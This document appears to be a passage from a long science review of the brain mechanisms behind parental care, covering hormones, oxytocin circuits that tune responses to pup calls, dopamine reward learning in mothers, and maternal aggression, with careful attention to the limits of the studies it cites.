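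Testosterone works against care in the same MPOA neurons. In the December 2025 study, deleting the receptor for androgens such as testosterone from the galanin neurons of eight adult virgin males stopped them from attacking pups and made them groom pups more than controls did. Putting an always-active androgen receptor in virgin females' neurons that make both galanin and the calcitonin receptor reduced the number of females that retrieved pups. Castration also makes males less aggressive toward pups, and these neurons are one place where that effect could arise.

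Gene activity in these neurons hardly differed between fathers and virgin males, which suggests that fathers don't become caring because testosterone acts less on the neurons. The researchers think the change happens earlier in the pathway, perhaps in the vomeronasal organ, which responds less to pups in fathers. Mothers and fathers may reach similar behavior by different means, with hormones rebuilding the care circuit in mothers and the signals that suppress it weakening in fathers.

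### Pregnancy and the human brain

Human brains also change during pregnancy. Jamieson and Kohl report that the volume of gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, changes across much of the brain. These changes follow hormone levels and correlate with how strongly mothers later respond to infants and with the quality of their attachment. Studies that scanned women repeatedly found lasting changes in cortical thickness and in the structure of white matter, which contains the long fibers between brain regions. In midlife, the brains of women who have given birth look slightly younger on scans than those of women who haven't.

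These scans measure changes in brain volume, which could come from spines, supporting cells, blood vessels or fluid. Scans can't distinguish between these causes, so they don't show whether the changes found in mice also occur in humans. *The Molecular and Cellular Basis of Physiological Changes in Pregnancy* (2025) lists new neurons, new spines, added insulation around nerve fibers and changes in several kinds of supporting cell among the effects of steroid hormones during pregnancy. Most of that evidence comes from rodents. The mouse experiments also concern a few thousand neurons in the hypothalamus, whereas the human changes are spread across much of the brain.

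The hormone correlations are hard to interpret too. The way progesterone and estradiol change together late in pregnancy predicts how sensitive a mother will later be to her baby, which agrees with the rat and mouse experiments on hormone order. But many other things change during pregnancy, including a woman's sleep, weight, stress and expectations, and after birth she spends many hours a day with her baby. Comparing mothers with women who have never been pregnant can't separate these causes, but comparing them with adoptive mothers would help, since adoptive mothers gain the experience of caring for a child without the pregnancy.

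Georgescu and colleagues report that women with low placental lactogen are more likely to be depressed during pregnancy. Low placental lactogen may contribute to the depression, but it may also be partly a marker of another factor, such as obesity, which is associated with low levels of the hormone and raises the risk of depression after birth.

The same caution applies to hormones in human fathers. In several mammals with paternal care, a male's hormones begin to change while his mate is still pregnant, so there is reason to look for a similar change in men. But if involved fathers had lower testosterone or higher prolactin than other men, the hormones could have made them more caring, or caring for a baby or sleeping poorly could have changed their hormones. Measuring the same men before and after they become fathers would show which change came first. Showing that a hormone affects a father's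 behavior would require changing its level, as the mouse experiments did.

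## What oxytocin does in caregiving

The hormones of pregnancy prepare a mother's brain over days or weeks. Oxytocin acts faster. Birth, suckling or a crying pup can make neurons release it within minutes. People probably associate oxytocin with parental love more than any other hormone. Good experiments support that reputation, but mice bred without oxytocin can still be competent parents. An account of what oxytocin does has to explain both findings.

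### From the hypothalamus to the blood and the brain

Most of the brain's oxytocin neurons are in two parts of the hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus and the supraoptic nucleus. Large neurons in both send oxytocin to the back of the pituitary, which releases it into the blood. Smaller neurons send it to other parts of the brain. Leff-Gelman and colleagues report that fibers from the paraventricular nucleus reach the cortex, thalamus, amygdala, striatum and hippocampus. The olfactory bulb has many oxytocin receptors but receives no direct oxytocin fibers. It seems to get its oxytocin from the fluid around the brain during birth and mating.

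Galanin neurons in the MPOA apparently receive no direct input from the large oxytocin neurons of the paraventricular nucleus. Oxytocin may therefore affect them indirectly, for example through the neighboring cells that prolactin makes sensitive to oxytocin.

Jamieson and Kohl report that birth releases oxytocin into the blood and brain while the MPOA and BNST briefly make more of its receptor. Suckling then triggers bursts of oxytocin that eject milk. A recent preprint reports that astrocytes, supporting cells that normally surround the oxytocin neurons, pull back around birth, which lets the neurons release more oxytocin in response to young.

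Researchers can use Caesarean delivery to test how much birth itself contributes to maternal behavior. Early studies found that rats still showed substantial maternal behavior after a Caesarean, so pregnancy must do much to prepare them. More recent work found that these mothers retrieved pups later and groomed them less, and that giving the mothers oxytocin partly corrected this. Pain or the anesthetic may explain some of the remaining difference.

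### How a pup's cries reach the oxytocin neurons

Blood oxytocin rises in many nursing women when they hear a baby cry, and some eject milk. Valtcheva, Issa and colleagues looked for the pathway responsible in mice (*Neural circuitry for maternal oxytocin release induced by infant cries*, 2023). They played pup distress calls to awake mothers while recording from neurons in the paraventricular nucleus.

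After a set of 15 to 18 pup calls, the average firing rate of 11 oxytocin neurons rose from 2.9 to 5.0 spikes a second, while the rate of neighboring neurons did not change significantly. The oxytocin neurons' activity built up over about 25 seconds, rather than responding to each call as it came, and outlasted the sound. Pure tones and adult mouse calls had no such effect, and pup calls did not significantly activate these neurons in virgins.

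The posterior intralaminar thalamus connects directly to the oxytocin neurons and receives sound information from the inferior colliculus and, less often, from the auditory cortex. None of the main auditory areas connects directly to the oxytocin neurons. In brain slices, 50 of 67 oxytocin neurons responded when researchers stimulated the fibers from this part of the thalamus, but the input was too weak to make the neurons fire.

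The explanation seems to be that repeated calls weaken the inhibition that normally keeps oxytocin neurons quiet. Valtcheva and colleagues imitated the thalamic response to pup calls by stimulating the fibers in one-second bursts every two seconds for three minutes. The oxytocin neurons' excitatory inputs stayed the same, but their inhibitory inputs weakened, probably because the neurons had withdrawn some GABA receptors from the cell surface. The same excitation was now more likely to make them fire. Much shorter bursts, like the thalamic response to a pure tone, did not have this effect.

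The stimulation also did not weaken inhibition any further in slices from mothers that had just been listening to pup calls, which suggests that the calls had already weakened it. This would explain why it takes sustained crying, rather than a single squeak, to release a lot of oxytocin. The release lasts roughly five minutes, according to NYU Langone (2023), where the team worked.

When a drug silenced the thalamic neurons that project to the paraventricular nucleus, mothers no longer preferred a speaker playing pup calls. They also retrieved fewer pups, but only in the second half of a ten-trial test, so the pathway may matter more for continuing to retrieve pups than for starting. However, the drug silences the whole neuron, including any branches to other regions, so the deficit may not come entirely from a lack of oxytocin.

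### Infusion and blockade

Oxytocin was first linked to caregiving by experiments that put it directly into the brain. Pedersen and Prange reported in 1979 that infusing it into the brain's fluid-filled spaces could make virgin female rats behave maternally. Kendrick and colleagues reported a similar effect in sheep in 1987. Summarizing the work on both species, Jamieson and Kohl write that oxytocin in the brain promotes maternal behavior and that blocking it delays the onset of care. Animals with blocked oxytocin receptors therefore still begin to give care, but later.

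An infusion reaches many regions at once, possibly at concentrations the brain never produces, so it can't show where oxytocin normally acts. The distribution of receptors gives some hints. *Oxytocin and Estrogen Receptor β in the Brain* reports that female rats that provide a lot of maternal care have more oxytocin receptors in the MPOA, the BNST and several other regions. But these rats had also received a lot of care as pups, so their upbringing could have changed both their receptors and their behavior.

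Reviewers disagree about oxytocin's importance, partly because they are writing about different species. *Failure in the mother-young communication in domestic mammals* calls it the main modulator of maternal responses around birth, while Miyamichi considers its role in female mice relatively moderate. A ewe has to learn the smell of her own lamb within hours of giving birth. Mice will retrieve other females' pups, so they may have less need for a hormone that speeds up bonding.

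### Tuning the auditory cortex to pup calls

Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, identified one place where oxytocin acts and what it does there. They screened virgin female mice and excluded the 30% or so that retrieved or mauled a pup. In each trial, a mouse had two minutes to carry a pup across an arena to a nest. The difficulty of this test may explain why most of the virgins failed it, even though virgin female laboratory mice often care for pups in their home cages.

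The virgins then lived with a mother and her litter. Within 12 hours, 20 of 36 virgins given oxytocin injections had retrieved at least one pup, compared with 6 of 27 given salt solution. Using light to activate the virgins' own oxytocin neurons also worked, with 5 of 7 retrieving. The virgins given salt solution generally needed at least two days. Once virgins had learned to retrieve, they did it about as reliably and quickly as mothers. Oxytocin also helped virgins that lived alone and met pups only during the tests. After six days, 9 of 19 had retrieved a pup, compared with 2 of 16 controls.

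Several results pointed to the left auditory cortex. In virgins, about 20% of its cells had oxytocin receptors, compared with 14% on the right. Temporarily silencing the left side in experienced females cut their retrieval rate from 97% to 49%. Silencing the right side had no significant effect, although the team tested only five animals. When the team delivered oxytocin into the left auditory cortex of inexperienced virgins, 12 of 16 retrieved pups within 12 hours, compared with 3 of 11 controls.

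*Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* describes a later test with a form of oxytocin that stays inactive until light releases it. Virgins in both groups received the same infusion into the left auditory cortex, and those with the light turned on began retrieving pups more within 12 hours. The infusion itself therefore probably did not cause the improvement.

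To find out what oxytocin changes, Marlin and colleagues recorded from neurons in the left auditory cortex of anesthetized females. Pup calls made these neurons fire more, and with more consistent timing across repeats of the same call, in mothers and experienced virgins than in inexperienced virgins. Responses to pure tones did not differ between the groups.

Neurons in all three groups received about the same amount of excitation and inhibition. In mothers and experienced virgins, calls that produced more excitation also produced more inhibition (correlations of 0.67 and 0.62), and the two rose and fell together during a call. In inexperienced virgins, the correlation was −0.13.

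Matched inhibition can make a neuron's timing more precise because it cancels most of the excitation. The neuron then fires only in the brief moments when excitation exceeds inhibition, which come at the same points in the call every time. A simulated neuron given the recorded inputs did this.

The team then reproduced the change in inexperienced virgins by pairing pup calls with oxytocin supplied to the cortex for three to five minutes. Inhibition began to fall within a minute and soon dropped by about a third. Excitation grew more slowly, by about 44%. By then the neurons fired more in response to the calls, but their timing was still inconsistent. Over about the next hour, inhibition recovered and its pattern became more like that of excitation. The correlation between the two rose from −0.07 before the pairing to 0.24 one to three hours after it, and the neurons' timing became more consistent.

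Oxytocin therefore briefly lets the cortex learn that a sound is important. This could happen whether or not the mouse feels affection for the pup. Learning also changes more than one part of the brain. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, a 2026 preprint, examines how responses to the calls change across the brain.

If the cortex needs oxytocin only while it is learning, blocking oxytocin afterward should have no effect. Marlin and colleagues infused one of two oxytocin receptor blockers into the left auditory cortex of experienced females. Average retrieval fell from 96% to 80% in eight animals given one blocker, and from 100% to 87% in three animals given the other. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest continuing role for oxytocin.

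### Learning from an experienced mother

Pup calls don't activate a virgin's oxytocin neurons, so something else must supply the oxytocin while she hears them. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, looked for the source by filming cages continuously for days.

Fourteen virgin females that lived with a mother and her pups began retrieving pups reliably on the second day, earlier than ten virgins that lived with only pups. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back, which the team called shepherding. Virgins that were shepherded more often on the first day retrieved more pups at the end of that day (a correlation of 0.75). Shepherding and entering a nest with pups in it both activated the virgins' oxytocin neurons. A virgin in a busy nest is therefore likely to have oxytocin in her brain when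 pups are calling.

Virgins could also learn without living with the family. In another experiment, a mother retrieved pups 40 times over four days while some virgins watched through a transparent barrier and others were behind an opaque one. The team tested the virgins about half an hour after each day's session.

| Condition during the mother's retrievals | Virgins that began retrieving |
|---|---|
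| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Transparent barrier, virgins without the oxytocin receptor | 3 of 10 |
| Transparent barrier, salt solution in the left auditory cortex | 7 of 9 |
| Transparent barrier, oxytocin blocker in the left auditory cortex | 2 of 10 |

The barrier results show that virgins need to see the mother. The blocker gives the best evidence that they also need oxytocin, because it acted in one place and in otherwise normal adults. The result for virgins without the receptor also suggests this, but the difference (3 of 10 against 12 of 19) is modest for groups of this size.

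Carcea and colleagues traced a direct connection from the superior colliculus, a visual center in the midbrain, to the oxytocin neurons. Stimulating this connection made up for a blocked view. Four of five virgins behind an opaque barrier learned to retrieve pups with stimulation, compared with one of six controls.

Watching the mother may have promoted parental behavior in the virgins because the sight of another mouse is arousing enough to release oxytocin, rather than because they were copying her. Jamieson and Kohl describe a recent preprint in which even videos of adult mice in a non-parental setting promoted parental behavior, through the same connection. Some neurons in the paraventricular nucleus fired both when a virgin watched a retrieval and when she later performed one, which fits imitation but doesn't establish it.

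### Mice and voles that lack oxytocin signaling

In 1996, Nishimori and colleagues reported that mouse mothers bred without the oxytocin gene could not nurse, but that oxytocin was not essential for giving birth or for reproductive behavior. Jamieson and Kohl conclude from this and later work that mice without oxytocin or its receptor take longer to start caring for pups, but have surprisingly subtle deficits once they do.

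Rich, deCárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *Impairments in the Initiation of Maternal Behavior in Oxytocin Receptor Knockout Mice*, studied mice that lacked the oxytocin receptor throughout the body. According to *Involvement of oxytocin receptor deficiency in psychiatric disorders and behavioral abnormalities*, these mothers abandoned their pups more often than controls did. Earlier researchers had tested such mothers only in the first few hours after birth, because the mothers can't feed their pups.

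A lack of milk probably doesn't fully explain the abandonment. Mothers without the receptor in the forebrain also abandon their first litters, as Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024) note in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset of maternal behavior*. Deleting the receptor in the forebrain should leave the receptors in the breast intact.

By contrast, *Oxytocin Facilitates Allomaternal Behavior under Stress in Laboratory Mice* found that mothers, fathers and virgins of both sexes without oxytocin signaling treated pups much as their normal littermates did when the experimenters minimized stress. But when the experimenters restrained virgin females just before the test, those without the oxytocin receptor retrieved fewer pups. Stress may therefore explain part of the disagreement between laboratories, because a first birth is stressful even in a quiet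 cage and laboratories differ in how much they handle their animals.

In 2023, Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without the oxytocin receptor still formed pair bonds and reared young. Prairie voles form lasting pairs in which both parents look after the young, and drug studies had made them a leading example of oxytocin's role in bonding.

### Why the deficits are so small

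Animals with these lifelong mutations may have compensated for the missing oxytocin as they developed. If this were the main reason their deficits are small, suddenly shutting down oxytocin neurons in a normal adult should badly disrupt care. When Carcea and colleagues did this with a drug in virgin females, it delayed the start of retrieval but had little effect on those that already retrieved. They cite a similar result in first-time mothers. Established care evidently doesn't depend much on oxytocin, even in animals that have had no chance to compensate.

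Compensation could still hide a larger role for oxytocin in the onset of care, as it may have done for prolactin. Witchey and colleagues used a virus to target the oxytocin receptor in one small region, the shell of the nucleus accumbens, and concluded that normal care can't begin without the receptor there.

Another possible explanation is that vasopressin substitutes for oxytocin. The two peptides are very similar, and each can activate the other's receptors. Jamieson and Kohl report that infusing vasopressin into the brains of rats increases caregiving, while blocking two of its receptors, V1a and V1b, reduces it.

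*Oxytocin Facilitates Allomaternal Behavior under Stress in Laboratory Mice* tested this idea by removing both systems. One line of mice lacked the oxytocin receptor and both these vasopressin receptors. Another lacked oxytocin, the same two vasopressin receptors and a further hypothalamic peptide. If vasopressin had been compensating for the loss of oxytocin through these receptors, the mice should have cared for pups poorly, but under low stress they did not.

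In stressed virgins, removing the V1b receptor eliminated the retrieval deficit caused by the missing oxytocin receptor. Vasopressin therefore seems to have contributed to the deficit in these animals rather than substituted for oxytocin. But these mutations were also lifelong, so a third system could have compensated for the loss of both receptors.

The best-supported explanation is that oxytocin matters most while an animal is starting to care for young and learning what their signals mean. This would explain why blockade delays care, why silencing oxytocin neurons matters mainly before retrieval begins, and why the mutants are slow to start. Oxytocin probably still has some effect afterward, since silencing the thalamic pathway reduced retrieval in mice that were already mothers, and oxytocin also acts on mothers' dopamine neurons. Experienced parents may still benefit from it when they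 are under stress or have to retrieve many pups in a row.

### Oxytocin in human parents

The human evidence is much thinner, and most of it is correlational. Blood oxytocin rises when nursing mothers hear crying, which fits the mouse pathway, but blood levels are a poor guide to oxytocin in the brain. Leff-Gelman and colleagues describe a study of mothers with depression in which low oxytocin in the mother was associated with a weaker oxytocin response in her child. Mother and child share genes and a household, so this doesn't show that the mother's low oxytocin caused the child's weaker response.

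Brain scans have similar limits. *Parental brain* describes a study of 17 mothers two to four weeks after birth. The insula, amygdala and other regions responded more strongly to their own baby's cry in mothers who breastfed than in those who used formula. Breastfeeding releases oxytocin, but mothers who breastfeed may also differ in health, sleep or time spent holding the baby.

*Fathers today* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 350 participants, in which infant crying activated the auditory cortex more in parents than in non-parents. This resembles the difference between experienced and inexperienced mice, except that it appeared on both sides of the brain. Oxytocin, practice or many other differences between the groups could explain it.

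Only an experiment that changes oxytocin can separate these causes. Mah and colleagues gave mothers with postnatal depression a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. According to *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness*, the mothers rated recorded cries as more urgent after oxytocin and favored a quicker response. This is consistent with oxytocin making infant sounds more noticeable to people too.

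But rating a recording is very different from looking after a baby, and it is uncertain how much of a nasal dose reaches the brain. Mothers with depression may also respond differently from other parents. *Fathers today* describes the design of a randomized trial of oxytocin and vasopressin in fathers, which would test whether the effect extends beyond mothers.

### The "love hormone" label

The best-understood effect of oxytocin on care is that it helps neurons in the auditory cortex respond reliably to a squeak. Animals without the oxytocin receptor can bond with a partner and rear young, so attachment doesn't depend on this one molecule. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin shapes both mouse mom and pup behavior* notes that people commonly call oxytocin the "love" or "cuddle" hormone, and scientific reviews use similar language, but this describes the experimental findings poorly.

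The label has some basis, because human love includes noticing a baby's needs and responding quickly, and oxytocin seems to help with both. But attention can serve other ends, and oxytocin also increases mothers' attacks on intruders. Larry Young, a neuroscientist known for studying oxytocin in voles, told National Geographic that he liked the auditory cortex study because it avoided giving the molecule "fluffy psychological traits".

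The label also leaves out the infant's side of the relationship. The Transmitter describes a study in which mouse pups' own oxytocin neurons affected their distress calls and their behavior once back with their mother.

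## Dopamine and the reward value of infants

Oxytocin helps a mother respond to a pup's call, but she also has to be willing to leave the nest, fetch the pup and do it again when another strays. Animals will often work for a reward, which behavioral researchers define as an outcome that makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever led to it. This definition leaves open what the animal feels. Pups are rewarding in this sense to mother rats and mice, and much of the research on why has focused on dopamine.

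### Working for pups and choosing them over cocaine

The most direct test of whether pups are rewarding is to give a mother a lever that delivers one. Wilsoncroft reported in 1969 that mother rats press a bar for pups, and Lee, Clancy and Fleming found the same in 1999. *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which lactating mice pressed a lever for pups much more often than virgins did. Virgin female laboratory mice usually care for pups they come across, so an animal may look after a pup without being willing to work hard to get one.

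Lever pressing measures how much effort an animal will make for a pup at that moment. It also depends on how active the animal is and how well it has learned to use the lever, so a drug can reduce pressing without making pups less attractive.

Conditioned place preference tests an animal's attraction to a reward without requiring the animal to work for it. The animal repeatedly experiences one reward in one compartment and another reward, or nothing, in a second compartment that looks and feels different. The experimenter then removes the rewards and lets the animal move freely between the compartments. If it spends most of its time in one compartment, it was probably more attracted to the reward it experienced there. The test depends on the animal remembering what it experienced in each compartment.

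Researchers have used this method to compare pups with cocaine. According to *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect*, the results show that lactating rats find pups more rewarding. Jamieson and Kohl write that rats can press a lever more for pups than for cocaine, but the 2005 study they cite, by Mattson and Morrell, measured place preference.

The preference for pups also depends on timing and dose. Mattson and colleagues reported in 2001 that mother rats preferred the pup compartment on day 8 after birth but the cocaine compartment by day 16. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) trained mothers on days 4 to 7 and tested them on day 8. Each training day, a mother spent an hour in one compartment with her eight pups and later spent half an hour in the other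 after a cocaine injection.

The experimenters chose a low dose of cocaine, 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, because it splits mothers fairly evenly between the two compartments. The result therefore doesn't show whether mothers prefer pups or cocaine in general. The mothers had also spent two hours away from their pups before each session with them, which may have made the pups more attractive.

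An even split makes it easier to find out what influences the choice. Pereira and Morrell put a local anesthetic into small parts of the medial prefrontal cortex just before the test. When they silenced the prelimbic cortex, 5 of 7 mothers preferred the pup compartment and none the cocaine compartment. When they silenced the infralimbic cortex, about a millimeter away, 7 of 9 preferred the cocaine compartment and none the pup compartment.

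The anesthetic had no effect on mothers that had learned about only pups or only cocaine, so both areas seem to matter mainly when a mother chooses between two rewards. The groups were small, but the anesthetic pushed the choice in opposite directions, which a general disturbance would not have done.

Pereira and Morrell cite their earlier finding that mothers need a working MPOA to choose pup cues over cocaine cues. According to *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area*, Mattson and Morrell found that the MPOA was the only area more active when mothers preferred pup cues.

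### From the MPOA to the nucleus accumbens

Jamieson and Kohl describe a long-standing model of how the MPOA could make pups attractive. In this model, hormones and pup cues activate the MPOA, which activates dopamine neurons in the VTA. These neurons release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The dopamine increases the power of pup cues to attract the mother (their incentive salience), so she approaches the pup and cares for it. Michael Numan's version of the model adds the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output.

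Tests by Kohl and colleagues support the link from the MPOA to the VTA, since activating or inhibiting that pathway changed how often mice climbed a barrier to reach pups. Leff-Gelman and colleagues note that the MPOA may also connect directly to the accumbens.

Most of the evidence on dopamine itself comes from removing or blocking it in mother rats. Jamieson and Kohl report that mothers depleted of dopamine responded less to pups and were worse at retrieving them. Temporarily inactivating the VTA caused similar problems. Damaging the shell (outer part) of the accumbens or blocking dopamine receptors there impaired both retrieval and grooming.

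Keer and Stern reported in 1999 that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens of lactating rats reduced retrieval and licking but increased nursing. Day and Shea (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward*, distinguish active care, such as retrieval and nest building, from still states, such as nursing and crouching. A mother has to stay still while her pups suckle, so a drug that makes her less inclined to move could increase nursing. The increase is hard to explain if the drug simply made mothers lose interest in their pups.

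However, Leff-Gelman and colleagues report that temporarily inactivating the VTA stops nursing as well. The VTA contains non-dopamine neurons and also sends dopamine to the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, so inactivating it has much broader effects than blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens.

The model is probably incomplete in other ways. *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* reports that disrupting dopamine receptors in the MPOA impairs care, so dopamine also acts at the start of the proposed pathway. Henschen and colleagues reported in 2013 that restoring dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum, a neighboring region involved in movement and habits, was enough for some active maternal behavior in female mice. More dopamine doesn't always improve care, either. Cocaine raises dopamine, but rats that receive it before giving birth take worse care of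 their pups.

### Reward prediction error

The model explains why a mother approaches a pup, but not how she gets better at retrieving one. Theories of reinforcement learning propose that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. This difference is the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The term r is the reward the animal has just received. V(now) is the total reward it predicted from its current situation, and V(next) is the total it predicts from the situation it is moving into. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each experience, the animal adds a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, to V(now).

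Suppose touching a pup gives a reward of 1, no further reward follows, and the learning rate is 0.5. A mouse that has never met a pup initially predicts a reward of 0.

| Encounter | Prediction before contact | δ at contact | Prediction afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error shrinks because the mouse increasingly expects the reward, although the pup is worth just as much to it as before. If the pup were missing on the fourth occasion, δ would be 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

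The error can also move to an earlier event. Suppose a door always opens just before the mouse reaches the pup, and the mouse can't tell when it will open. The predictions in the table now start when the door opens. If γ is 1, the opening produces errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 on the three encounters, while the errors at contact are still 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

An experiment described in The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* suggests how the brain may compute this. Input from the striatum seems to cause a burst of activity in dopamine neurons, closely followed by inhibition. The neurons therefore roughly subtract what has just happened from what is happening now.

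### Dopamine as mice learn to retrieve

*A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether dopamine neurons signal prediction errors about pups. The researchers recorded from these neurons in the VTA of virgin females learning to retrieve pups. The signal began when a female touched a pup and peaked just after she lifted it. Early in learning, it was about as large as the response to an unexpected treat.

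Six of the females lived with a mother and her litter. Their dopamine signal fell sharply after the first day, and they quickly got better at retrieving. Seven others met pups for only five trials a day, and their signal stayed high while they retrieved less well. Three more lived apart from pups but had about 24 trials a day, and their signal fell as it had in the first group. Practice therefore seems to matter more than constant contact with pups, although this is based on only three animals.

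A falling signal could also mean that the mice found pups less rewarding over time. To distinguish between these explanations, the team trained mice on a task in which one tone usually meant they could reach a pup behind a sliding door and another usually meant they couldn't. Across 13 mice, the response to the door opening grew with training while the response to the pup shrank. An unexpected pup produced a larger response than an expected one, and a missing pup produced a small dip. These results match the worked example and are hard to explain as a loss of interest.

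Most mice barely responded to the tone. This fits the theory less well, since the theory predicts that the response should move to the earliest sign of a pup, which was the tone. The mice must still have learned something about the tones, because they were surprised when a pup followed the wrong one.

Xie and colleagues also found that after a trial with a large dopamine signal, a female tended to approach the next pup faster than she had the last one. They take this as evidence that she updates her behavior after each trial. But large signals also tended to occur on slow trials, and an unusually slow trial is likely to be followed by a faster one anyway, so the correlation could arise without learning.

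An inhibition experiment provides better evidence. On every other trial, the team used light to silence dopamine neurons in seven females whenever their snouts were close to a pup. These females were much slower to retrieve pups at first than eight controls, and needed more trials to perform as well. Most of the delay came before they reached the pup. They were just as slow on trials without the light, so the light was not interfering with their movement. *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice* (2022), the journal version of the study, concludes that dopamine gradually refines retrieval through reinforcement learning.

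This seems to conflict with the rat experiments, in which removing or blocking dopamine impaired mothers that already knew how to retrieve. But those treatments reduced dopamine signaling throughout the test, including before the mother set off, whereas Xie and colleagues silenced the neurons only when the animal was near the pup. Brief bursts of dopamine may help an animal learn, and a steadier background level may motivate it to approach.

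Several other regions may shape this learning signal. One candidate is the tail of the VTA, which helps control dopamine neurons and contributes to prediction errors. In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that cues that predicted pups activated this region in mother rats.

The lateral habenula, which responds to disappointing events, may contribute too. *The Lateral Habenula Is Necessary for Maternal Behavior* (Benedict, Cudmore and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to argue that silencing the habenula keeps first-time mouse mothers from learning to retrieve pups.

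The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and helps evaluate outcomes, also affects dopamine neurons. In 2025, Tasaka and colleagues reported that silencing this area in female mice weakened the neurons' response as the mice retrieved pups. Jamieson and Kohl cite the study as evidence that this area helps virgin females learn to care for pups, probably through its effect on dopamine.

None of these experiments explains why touching a pup is rewarding, and the equation doesn't either, because r is one of its inputs. Xie and colleagues conclude that social contact is itself the primary reward, but Jamieson and Kohl consider it an open question how infant cues acquire their positive value.

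### Why some mothers lick their pups more

Mother rats differ consistently in how much they lick and groom their pups. Champagne and colleagues (2004) measured dopamine in the accumbens shell while mothers were with their litters. Dopamine rose shortly before a mother began to lick, and larger and longer rises accompanied longer bouts of licking. The rises were also larger in mothers that habitually licked a lot.

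The team then gave low-licking mothers a drug that slows the removal of dopamine. Their dopamine signal and licking both rose to about the level of high-licking mothers. This is good evidence that dopamine contributes to the difference in licking between mothers, although the drug acted on the whole brain.

Oxytocin seems to be part of the cause. In *Oxytocin-Dopamine Interactions Mediate Variations in Maternal Behavior in the Rat*, Shahrokh, Zhang and colleagues (2010) report evidence that oxytocin acts directly in the VTA to increase dopamine release in the accumbens. Blocking oxytocin receptors eliminates the differences in licking between mothers. Oxytocin can therefore affect how much care an established mother gives, even though she may not need it to retrieve her pups.

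*The role of interindividual licking received and dopamine genotype* found a weaker relationship. Mothers with more dopamine in the accumbens licked their pups more, but the correlation was only 0.35, so dopamine levels accounted for about 12% of the variation in licking. The relationship may have been weaker because the study compared overall dopamine levels instead of the brief rises that accompany licking.

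*A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* reports that females with more experience of pups have a larger dopamine response to them in the accumbens shell, but in the mice that Xie and colleagues studied, the dopamine response fell with practice. These findings could both be true if dopamine neurons respond less at the moment of contact while more dopamine builds up in the accumbens over a longer encounter. Recording the neurons' activity and accumbens dopamine in the same animals would test this.

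### Brain scans of human mothers

Strathearn and colleagues (2008) used functional MRI to scan 28 first-time mothers while they looked at photographs of their own baby, aged 5 to 10 months, and of a baby they didn't know. Photographs of their own baby produced stronger responses in several reward regions, including the area around the VTA and the striatum. Their own baby's happy face activated some dopamine-related regions that its neutral and sad faces did not.

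These results fit the animal work, but functional MRI can't show whether dopamine was released. The difference in response may also partly reflect familiarity, since a mother knows her own baby much better than a stranger's. Adding photographs of a friend's baby she often sees would help separate familiarity from attachment. The study also can't show whether fathers or adoptive parents respond the same way, or whether a stronger response to a photograph leads to better care.

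Brain scans of rats suggest that motherhood can change how reward regions respond. *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* describes a study in which the reward regions of lactating rats responded more to pups than to cocaine, while those of virgins responded more to cocaine.

### Wanting contact, learning to care and valuing the infant's welfare

Dopamine could make a mother want contact with her pups, help her learn how to look after them, or make her value their welfare for its own sake. The evidence is strongest that it makes her want contact. Mothers work to get access to pups and return to places where they encountered them, and interfering with dopamine makes mothers less likely to fetch pups.

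But an animal can want contact with pups without caring for them. The virgin males that Kohl and colleagues made keener to reach pups then attacked them. Pereira and Morrell found that mothers with a silenced infralimbic cortex still preferred a compartment where they had met pups to one that had been empty. But when the experimenters scattered the litter in the home cage, none of seven mothers with this area silenced gathered all eight pups, and three retrieved none. They spent most of the test away from their pups, eating, drinking or resting.

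The inhibition experiment by Xie and colleagues gives good evidence that dopamine helps mice learn to retrieve pups. It doesn't show whether they learn to groom or nurse in the same way. Blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens increases nursing, so nursing doesn't seem to need much dopamine there.

The experiments don't show that dopamine makes a mother value her pups' welfare, because contact with the pups and benefit to them nearly always occurred together. Retrieving a cold pup, for example, both warms it and brings the mother into contact with it. The human scans don't separate the two either, since a mother may enjoy seeing her baby smile whether or not she is thinking about its welfare.

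A better test would give a mother rat a lever that warms a cold pup she can hear but cannot reach. If she kept pressing it, contact could not be the reward. But she might be pressing only to stop the pup's calls, so the experimenter would also need to offer a second lever that muffles the calls without warming the pup.

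## Defense of the young and oxytocin's link to in-group favoritism

A mother mouse that works to reach her pups will also fight to protect them. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* reports that in most rodent species, females become much more aggressive in the first week of lactation. This maternal aggression declines over the second half of lactation and disappears around weaning, or sooner if the mother loses her pups. Nursing females fight about as much as males do in the same kind of test, but their attacks seem more severe because they target vulnerable places such as the head and genitals.

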